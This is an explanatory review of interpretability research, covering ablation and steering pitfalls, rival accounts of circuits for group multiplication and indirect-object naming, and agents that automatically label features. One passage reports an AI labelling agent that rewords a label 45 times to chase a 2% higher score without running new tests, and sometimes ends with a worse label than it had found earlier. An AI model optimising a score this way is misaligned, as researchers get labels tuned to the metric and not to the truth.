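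Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that disables parts of the model at random. This model compensated despite being trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. The study ablated entire layers of one model, and the amount of compensation may differ for single heads or features. Hu and colleagues cite later work on attention heads in which compensation also varied from input to input.

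Measuring a component's direct effect, with later components held at their original values, can reveal a contribution that compensation hides. But it misses components that work through others. In the same model, ablating early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were almost zero. Ablating components together can also reveal hidden contributions. If either of two heads can supply the answer, removing one may have no effect until the other is removed too. How much an ablation reveals also depends on what replaces the original activation, and this choice matters even more in studies of whole circuits.

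### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers usually report the average effect of an intervention over many prompts. If steering raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30, the average effect is a rise of 0.08. If both changes grow in proportion to the steering strength, the average also rises smoothly, even though the desired answer keeps getting less likely on 30% of the prompts.

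*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, reports that steering a model on questions about gun rights smoothly increased the average, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved in the opposite direction. The note does not give the exact share.

Its other example is an SAE feature that seemed important for completing a sentence with the right name. The feature's average effect over all the prompts supported this verdict, but its activations suggested that it was involved only when the names came in one particular order. The feature still had a role, so the claim only needed to be narrowed.

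The note recommends reporting the variance as well as the average. Plotting the effect on each prompt is more informative, since a large variance could also mean that the effect goes in the right direction on every prompt but differs in size. If researchers search afterwards for a group of prompts on which the intervention works, they may find one by chance. They can guard against this by choosing the groups in advance or testing the narrower claim on new prompts.

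### One feature, two correct labels

Even a reliable intervention may not support a label written from examples, because the inputs that activate a feature can differ from what it promotes in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only the inputs or only the outputs would lead to wrong predictions about the other.

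The team wrote output-based labels in two ways. One method calculates which words a feature's direction would favour if the model converted that direction straight into next-word scores. The other amplifies the feature and records which words' scores change most. Only the second method intervenes on the model, but the two often produced similar labels.

To test a label against outputs, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, then asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the label. Output-based labels usually did better on this test than labels based on top-activating examples, which were usually better at predicting what activates a feature. Labels that combined both kinds of information generally did best on both tests.

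This doesn't mean that input and output usually have nothing in common. The researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, considering labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
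| No clear relation | 13% |

Output-based labels also helped overturn some verdicts that a feature was "dead", meaning that no text in a dataset had activated it. New prompts built from the labels and their associated words activated 62% of the supposedly dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those from layers of neurons. In most successful cases, a single word or word piece after the usual start-of-text marker was enough.

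The steering test has its own weaknesses. Even the best labels were right only about 66% of the time for residual-stream features, and 45% to 50% for features from layers of neurons. Paulo and colleagues also point out that a strong enough intervention can make the model write the same thing whatever the prompt, so the effect is easy to describe but uninformative. Both teams therefore control how much an intervention changes the model's next-word probabilities.

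### What would justify "this component does X"?

No single intervention rules out all of these errors. For a claim such as "this direction tells the model which name came first", a convincing case would combine several tests:

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Patch between new prompts that differ only in the order of the names | The answer changes as the claim predicts | The direction was fitted to particular names, or the patch copied some other difference |
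| Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, then patch again | Most of the effect remains | The patch works through a normally unused pathway |
| Ablate the direction, both with later components free to react and with them held fixed | At least one version reduces the preference for the correct name | The model can respond to the direction but does not normally rely on it |
| Patch or steer along random directions with equal strength | The effect is much weaker or different | Any disturbance of that size would change the answer |
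| Check outputs that the claimed role should not affect | They stay about the same | The component has a broader role, such as helping the model recognise names at all |
| Plot the effect for each prompt and each order of names | Nearly all prompts move the predicted way | The average hides a group that moves the other way |
| Trace which components write to the direction and which read from it | Earlier components supply the names' order and later ones use it to choose a name | A different role would have the same effect on the answer |

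The check on outputs that should not change follows Hu and colleagues' advice to derive predictions from a specific role before testing it. Without such predictions, an intervention may show only that the component is "involved in the task."

The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found passes several of these tests. It worked on new names and sentence templates, and it still had its effect after the team removed the part that the name-copying heads do not read. It also receives input from the heads already known to supply the position signal. By contrast, the direction among the layer-8 neurons lost most of its effect when the team removed the disconnected part.

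How many of the tests are needed depends on the claim. Someone who wants to change a fact in a model may not mind using a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues argue that a widely used editing method can work through such a pathway, which would explain why it succeeds even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer, though it is good evidence that changing the layer can change the answer.

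## How have accounts of circuits changed on re-examination?

An account of a circuit describes the components involved, what each one passes on, and the algorithm they carry out together, so it gives later investigators more to confirm or correct than a label does. Researchers have re-examined two circuits unusually closely. One is in small networks that learn group multiplication, and the other, in GPT-2 small, picks the right name to end a sentence.

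### Three accounts of group multiplication

Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two of the 120 and has to name the single rearrangement that combines them. The rearrangements form a group, and combining two of them is multiplication in that group. The network has only 14,400 possible inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, so researchers can run every input and read every weight.

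Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, gave the first account. It relies on representations. A representation assigns each rearrangement a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Hours on a clock are a simpler example, since each hour corresponds to a rotation of 30 degrees. Adding 7 and 8 hours means rotating by 210 and 240 degrees, which ends at the same place as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. According to this account, the network works in three steps:

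1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them in the hidden layer.
3. It multiplies the result by the inverse of each possible answer's matrix and uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as that answer's score. The trace is largest when the two matrices cancel out, which happens for the correct answer.

For the clock, 3 o'clock would score 2, while 2 and 4 o'clock would each score about 1.73.

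Several results supported this account. Traces from two representations explained 85% of the variance in the network's output scores. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrix of the combined rearrangement from the hidden activations. When they removed the part of those activations that corresponded to the 4 × 4 product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 120 answers.

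Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron's input, before the step that turns negative values into zero, took only a few distinct values. These values corresponded to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

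In one of their examples, a neuron adds two numbers:

- The number for the first rearrangement depends only on where it puts the card from place 5. It is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5.
- The number for the second depends only on which place it takes the card for place 1 from. It is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5.

The numbers cancel when the two places match, which is exactly when the combined rearrangement moves the card from place 5 to place 1. An active neuron rules out that move, but an inactive one leaves it uncertain, because a negative sum also gives an activation of zero. Neurons for other pairs of places rule out other moves until only one answer remains, so no neuron needs to multiply matrices.

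Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers also left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. When they replaced the hidden layer's usual function with the absolute value, so that negative sums also activated a neuron, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts an improvement because each neuron can now detect every mismatch, but Stander and colleagues argue that the representation account does not predict one.

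They also failed to find matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except in the trivial odd-or-even case. They showed that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with traces, so the match between traces and output scores did not establish which algorithm the network used. For the 4 × 4 representation, the match can be exact. Suppose a network scores each answer by how many of the five cards it puts in the right place. The trace is always that number minus 1, so both algorithms rank the answers identically.

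### What the third account added

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had both described the individual neurons correctly, but neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. In all the networks Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined, each neuron belonged to a single representation and took nearly constant values on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how the hidden layer performs the multiplication. Stander and colleagues had shown that the two numbers cancel for the right moves, but many other sets of numbers would also cancel this way, and some would give wrong answers.

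The missing detail is that the neurons share their numbers. In the example, places 1 to 5 have the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Each of the 25 neurons represents one move, a combination of a starting place and a finishing place, and the same five numbers appear in all of them. An active neuron lowers the score of every answer that includes its move, relative to other answers. The correct answer includes five moves, and the neurons for all five are at zero, so they don't lower its score.

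For a wrong answer, the inputs to its five neurons are differences between the shared numbers. Each number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the five differences add to zero. They can't all be zero, because the answer is wrong, so at least one is positive and the answer loses points. If the neurons didn't share numbers, all five inputs could be negative and the wrong answer might not lose any points.

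The representation's 4 × 4 matrices move five evenly spaced vectors onto one another, just as the rearrangements move five cards. This explains why both earlier patterns appear in the same neurons, and why the networks in the first study learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and at least 100 for the other.

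Wu and colleagues then used the coset account and their own to compute guaranteed minimum accuracies for 100 newly trained networks, without running every input. (A later section explains such proofs.) The coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. The new account guaranteed near 100% accuracy for about half the networks and 0% for the others, an average of 50.4%. The team inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from the new account, for example because their neurons did not share the same numbers. The third verdict is therefore more precise than the earlier two but covers only about half the networks.

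A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions wherever the account left details open. Their repeat of the interventions is more damaging, because the results went in the same direction on a network that the coset account could not describe. Passing the intervention tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them would have counted strongly against it.

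### Why full access did not prevent disagreement

All three teams could see everything in the network, and the task has a complete mathematical theory, but they still had to choose what to look for. Chughtai and colleagues separated the weights into representations, while Stander and colleagues grouped the neurons' values by coset. Both patterns were there, so both searches succeeded. The first two teams' ablations also had similar results, because removing neurons that carry both patterns damages the network whichever pattern the researchers are studying.

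Later work has treated the dispute in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the coset results as refuting the claim that all such networks use the representation algorithm. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the networks as computing products with representations, and notes that the choice of representations varies between training runs.

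A theorem now supports one part of the first account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs. They proved that training almost always drives each neuron to a single representation (together with its complex conjugate). The weights also end up in a relationship that Wu and colleagues had observed in ordinary networks. The theorem covers how each neuron's weights develop, but for groups in which order matters, such as the card rearrangements, it does not establish how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

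McCracken and colleagues tried to reconcile rival accounts of a related task, addition on a clock with n hours. If n is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole clock, so the coset account is no use here. They instead defined approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together once the clock is reordered to suit a given neuron. Under this description, the "clock" and "pizza" circuits, which earlier researchers had treated as different, carry out the same general algorithm. The team found the pattern in several architectures and at several depths. The description fits this range of networks partly because it is more abstract and doesn't specify how a particular network combines its two inputs.

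### The indirect-object circuit

The second case began with *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name of the recipient, or indirect object. Makelov and colleagues later used the same task. One prompt begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". The model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

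Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, looking for the heads that influenced it most, then the heads that influenced those. They arrived at 26 attention heads in seven groups. Three groups do the main work:

- **Duplicate token heads** detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on its earlier position.
- **S-inhibition heads** use this information to turn the next group's attention away from "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
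- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two other groups help detect the repetition. Backup name movers take over if researchers disable the usual name movers, and negative name movers lower the score of the name that the others copy.

The first of the team's three criteria for a good circuit was faithfulness, meaning that the circuit should perform about as well as the whole model. The model's score for the correct name exceeded its score for the other name by 3.56 on average. When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, this gap changed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

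The second criterion was completeness. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who found only one would still get a perfect faithfulness score. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But when the researchers searched for the selections that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference.

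The third criterion, minimality, required every head to matter. For each head, the team found a situation in which removing it changed performance by at least 1% of the original score difference.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness was not enough. The simpler circuit left out the backup and negative name movers, among others, yet performed within 0.1 of the full model. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have been the better account. Removing random heads or whole groups exposed gaps in the simpler circuit much more easily than in the fuller one, though the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both.

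The account also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the addition. Adding another mention of John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account did not cover.

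### From negative name movers to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues had speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that its function had little to do with names. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

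The team found this pattern in 80% of the cases they sampled from those where the head helped the model most. The weights were consistent with the examples. For 85% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

McDougall and colleagues then replaced the head with a version that could only perform copy suppression. This changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as replacing the head's direct contribution with its average did, so they conclude that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does. The figure was 88.1% where the head mattered most. They do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

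The old label remains accurate for the sentences it came from. In those sentences, the word that earlier layers would copy is a name, so copy suppression looks like a mechanism specific to names. The deeper study broadened the label but did not change the head's place in the circuit. The hedging idea also remains possible, because removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

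The new description helped to explain why performance fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, a result that had puzzled them. McDougall and colleagues point out that the negative heads then have less of a prediction to suppress, so they subtract less. This accounts for 39% of the compensation among attention heads in this task. The backup heads compensate by a different mechanism that is still only partly understood. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* adds another cause, a rescaling step that any ablation disturbs, which may account for about 30% of such compensation across ordinary text.

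### The faithfulness score depends on the test

The 87% figure has also become harder to interpret. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, such as what to replace, with which values, and at which words. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

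Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing the outputs of entire heads. The heads in the circuit could therefore still send information to one another along connections outside it. Replacing every connection outside the circuit is a stricter test of the same claim.

The replacement values also affect what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues used averages from sentences with the same structure but three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but preserves the grammar, so the circuit only has to find the right name. With zeros instead, it would also have to supply the grammatical information. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices and that the best circuit for a task depends partly on the ablation, so a score means little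 without a description of the test.

Faithfulness scores can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that its preference for the expected continuation was more than three times the full model's. Another circuit scored 0.07. Copy suppression makes the first score less surprising, since a circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out components that push the other way.

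### Refining a hypothesis about induction heads

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a detailed hypothesis by randomising everything that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is that a head uses only the previous word, researchers can replace the head's input with one from another text that has the same previous word. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should stay about as good as before. The score is the share of performance that remains. It is 100% if the loss does not rise, and 0% if the loss rises as much as it does when researchers randomise everything.

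*Causal scrubbing* recommends starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this method to a two-layer model with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The refined hypothesis kept the basic idea but corrected the details, and it recovered more of the model's performance than the simple one.

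A hypothesis can capture much of a network's behaviour even when the scrubbed network predicts worse than a constant guess, so the percentages need to be read with care. This happened in Redwood's tests on another small network, which decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The broad claims about how it works recovered 88% to 93% of the loss. One of the final tests recovered 72%, but left a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have given a loss of only 0.57. The network was usually very confident, so the mistakes that scrubbing introduced added a lot to the loss.

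### Would two competent analysts agree?

A circuit is identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a good explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) builds on an argument by Méloux and colleagues that circuits need not be identifiable, even under the criteria that interpretability researchers use. The two cases above suggest two ways identifiability can fail. A model may contain several sets of components that each reproduce the behaviour, like the two parallel circuits in the completeness example. Or the same components may fit more than one algorithm, as when counting correctly placed cards and computing traces give the same ranking.

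Running the same test on more examples would not help in either situation, but a different kind of test might. Disabling one parallel circuit would reveal the other, and reading the neurons' values helped distinguish the card-counting and matrix algorithms. However, 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to check completeness for each one.

The argument shows that analysts could disagree, but not how often they would. Mahale measured this by running automated circuit discovery on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices, including the discovery method, the ablation, the measure of performance and the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen performance threshold.

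A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim was "early layers" with many components, at 41.1%, followed by "late layers" with few components, at 28.5%. Using the same performance measure throughout reduced disagreement to 59.4%. Holding any of the other choices constant left it above 70%.

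The median overlap between two circuits was only 4% of their combined connections, partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lay entirely inside one of 10,000 would have an overlap of 0.1%, and about 18% of all pairs combined these two sizes. A low overlap therefore does not always mean that two analyses found unrelated mechanisms.

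To remove the effect of size, Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections and dropped size from the claim. The claims still differed in 27.1% of pairs. With size left in the claim, the figure was almost the same, 27.5%, and it varied widely between sizes:

| Connections in the circuit | Settings that produced it | Pairs with different claims | Same, for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
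| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

(Selected sizes, from Mahale.)

The overall disagreement rate is mostly an average of 45% for the smallest circuits and 0% for the largest. The agreement among the largest circuits is uninformative, because a random selection of that many connections touches every part of the model and always leads to the same claim. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

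The discovered circuits contain real information. With size held fixed, claims based on them differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. This advantage comes from circuits with up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits agreed more often, again because they were spread across the whole model.

Mahale found that the circuits not only looked different but also behaved differently, so they were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

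Some of the circuits were also poor explanations. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51%, about what guessing between the two names would achieve, to 95%. A careful analyst would probably have rejected many of the smallest circuits, which produced a third of all the claims. The study also counts every combination of settings equally, although some are surely more popular than others. Over half of the claims came from a single performance measure. Mahale stresses that the results cover one model and one task. A repeat on Pythia-160M was planned but not yet done.

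Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file as evidence about a system. The analyst runs the analysis under every defensible setting and finds the share of settings that lead to the most common claim. The claim passes if this share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated level of disagreement. With α at 20%, the claim would need 80%, far more than the actual 41.1%. Even the simplest version of the claim, with only two possible answers, reached 72.9%. The rule measures only agreement, so a mistake that all the settings share would pass.

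An AI system could serve as a second analyst, but its answer may come from the first analyst's published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit. The response lists "canonical heads" from published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the repeated name's score, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers' attention. Where the response matches the published circuit, it is weak evidence that the circuit is right, because GPT-5 was drawing on the same publications.

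## What do more examples, candidate labels and rounds of testing buy?

A language model can label a feature from one set of examples for a small fraction of a cent. In several recent studies, spending more on extra examples, candidate labels or rounds of testing made labels narrower and better at predicting which new texts activate a feature. The returns usually diminished quickly, though, and some of the reported gains are smaller than they look.

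### Testing rival labels in rounds

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe FeatureExplainer, a program in which a language model tests several labels for a feature against one another:

1. The model writes candidate labels from the feature's top-activating examples. Users can add their own.
2. For each candidate, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. The program records the feature's activation on all 24.
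3. The program scores each candidate on seven measures. Two are versions of detection and fuzzing. Two more compare the activations on the two sets of texts, giving the size of the difference and its statistical significance. The other three measure how well the label's meaning matches the texts and the top-activating examples.
4. It ranks the candidates on each measure and averages the ranks.
5. The model looks at the measures with the weakest results and writes a revised label. Poor detection, for example, suggests that the label is too broad.
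6. The cycle repeats for about five rounds. It ends sooner if the leading label stays the same, its average rank hardly improves and new control texts reveal no more counterexamples.

If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the program reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

One feature in a Gemma 2 model was first given a label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. Revised labels added that the text was informal French. Texts written for the original label activated the feature about as much as the controls did, but texts for the second revision activated it 2.53 standard deviations more. The third revision meant almost the same thing as the second, yet its texts activated the feature 0.72 standard deviations less than the controls did. Such a large change suggests that results from 24 texts can be very noisy.

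Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared labels that a model writes in one shot with up to four revisions by the same model. A revision ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that refinement consistently beats one-shot labelling.

The win rates are weak evidence that revision improves labels, because one original label competed against as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the revisions would win 80% of the time. If the revisions were so alike that their scores rose and fell together, one would win 50% of the time. The results for Claude and Gemini are therefore compatible with anything from no improvement to a substantial one. Comparing the first label with the last on new texts would give a clearer answer.

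When the one-shot label still ranked first, the feature was usually polysemantic or hard to define. One such feature seemed to respond to medical research as well as to code and equations. All four revised labels ranked below the one-shot label. More rounds would probably not have helped, because no single short label fits such a feature.

### Where refinement helps

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of improvement from a similar program. It compared the program's labels with labels from Neuronpedia's method for 120 features in three language models, using GPT-5 for both. Averaged over the models and layers, the share of new sentences written from the label alone that strongly activated the feature rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with the program's. The correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out texts rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

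The first measure strictly tests precision, so the results suggest that refinement mainly corrects labels that are too broad. One feature in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" but was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". Some of the gain is unsurprising, because SAGE also revises its labels by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature.

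Starting with more candidate labels helped less. The correlation was 0.648 with 5 initial labels, 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15. Going from 10 to 15 used 19% more tokens per round and raised the correlation by only 0.003.

In a project for SPAR, an AI safety research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model. They found that its labels for 27 features were no better than one-shot labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. Haiku's labels averaged 81.6% and Delphi's averaged 83.8%.

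Sometimes the agent found a correct label midway through a run, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times trying to get a 2% higher score, without running any more tests.

Interpretability researchers then wrote labels for the same features by hand, and these averaged only 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how well any label can score. Their examples also suggest a problem with the scoring. The label "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a person's more complete label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

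The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things and used different language models. SAGE's largest gains were on sentences written to fit the label, and detection and fuzzing can miss labels that are too broad. Many one-shot labels also left little to correct. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 Delphi labels by hand, 31 met all their criteria and only two were factually wrong. Of the other 17, seven described what activates the feature, although its effect on the output explains it better.

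### Testing inputs and outputs together

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, address this last problem with a program called Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI). It tests three hypotheses about each feature. Their example is a feature that is active on words such as "kitten" and makes words such as "cute" more likely:

| Hypothesis | Example | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
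| Input | The feature responds to cats | Do texts that fit activate it, while similar texts outside the label do not? | 80% on each part |
| Output | It promotes affectionate words | Does the hypothesis cover the words that amplifying the feature makes more likely, and not those it makes less likely? | 0.5 out of 1 |
| Functional | Mentions of cats lead to affectionate language | Does a language model judge that the evidence supports this connection? | 4 out of 5 |

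After each round, DAFI revises only the hypotheses that failed and repeats the tests that the change affects. It stops when all three pass, when revision no longer helps, or after ten rounds. It then returns the best complete set of hypotheses.

Among 250 features from Gemma-2-2B, the share that passed all three tests rose from 8% to 80%. DAFI used an average of 2.92 rounds, and only eight features reached the limit of ten. Most of the improvement was in the output hypotheses, whose average score rose from 32.5% to 69.5%. The input score rose from 83.3% to 93.3%, and the weaker of its two parts did not change for 64% of features. Revision lowered the output score for 5.2% of features and the functional score for 6.4%.

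DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the hypotheses and judged them, which could have inflated the scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged the same evidence, it agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions on outputs and 80% of those on function. Two researchers who rated 40 features without seeing the scores agreed with 95% and 92.5% of the functional decisions. These checks reduce the concern that the judge was biased. But DAFI also used the scores that Liu and colleagues report to choose its final hypotheses, and judging the same evidence again does not correct for any inflation from that selection.

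Using more tokens did not guarantee better labels. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used 13.3 million tokens per feature with no budget limit, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million. It scored slightly higher on inputs (94.0% against 91.4%) but lower on outputs (54.8% against 66.7%), although it labelled only 25 features and DAFI labelled 100.

Experience with other features helped more. DAFI keeps notes on which revisions worked. After it had studied 120 features, the share of 50 new features that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.00 to 2.42.

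Refinement also partly made up for poorer starting examples. Liu and colleagues compared examples from Neuronpedia's large text collection with examples found by trying every token in the model's vocabulary in a very short context, which takes less compute. Refinement raised the input score from 82.1% to 91.4% with the Neuronpedia examples and from 72.7% to 88.5% with the vocabulary examples.

The kind of example can matter more than the number. For one feature, none of the 255,994 tokens produced any activation on its own, but when DAFI put "Despite" before each of them, 39 did.

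A label can get a perfect input score and still be incomplete. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for another feature were mostly the English word "the". The vocabulary search found related words in several languages, including the Italian "nella" ("in the"), and a label about such Italian words scored 100% on both parts of the input test. That label leaves out the English examples, but the test does not measure this omission because it uses texts written with the label in mind, not a sample of everything that activates the feature.

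Among 215 features whose input and output hypotheses both passed, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. In most of these cases, the connection between the two meanings made sense, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. For 7% of the 215, the evidence did not establish a connection. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

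The 70.7% figure depends on how different two meanings must be to count as different. Liu and colleagues assign different meanings to a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes". Their two human raters agreed on the category for only 70% of features.

### The best of a hundred candidates

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured what extra candidate labels add when the component is as small as a single weight. They mainly studied weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. They set each remaining weight to zero in turn and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 150 short programs to describe those places. One candidate program returned true wherever the current token was "import"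 or "from".

To score a candidate label, the researchers kept the weight only where the label was true and measured how much of the damage from removing the weight everywhere this prevented. They then repeated the test, keeping the weight only where the label was false. If the two tests prevent 90% and 15% of the damage, the score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, which is 0.85. A weight counted as interpretable if its best label scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions.

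In the sparse models, the share of interpretable weights rose with the number of candidate labels until about 100, then levelled off, while in ordinary dense models it stayed low. The choice of language model used as the explainer changed the share by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more interpretable weights. A weight may therefore go unlabelled because the explainer was weak or made too few attempts, rather than because the weight has no pattern.

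Adding more candidates also doesn't help if none of them can express the right answer. One weight affects whether the model closes a quotation. The best candidate that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same at the start and end of a string. When candidates could also use the previous eight tokens, the best score was 0.83.

The candidate that scores best out of many may just have been lucky. Suppose every candidate's true score is 0.5, and chance features of the test text add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of five will score about 0.62 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.75. With 100 candidates, the winner would reach the pass mark about half the time, although it is no better than the rest. Real candidates for the same weight resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but it still grows with the number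 of candidates.

The usual remedy is to choose a label on one sample of text and test it on another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this, then repeated the test on ten further samples:

| Model | Interpretable on the text used to choose the label | On one new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
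| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

More than half of the apparent successes in Pythia failed on the first new sample, but very few in the sparse code model did. The last column falls further partly because its standard is stricter, requiring an average score that is both high and clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would produce. So the 20-point drop for the code model is not all due to lucky choices.

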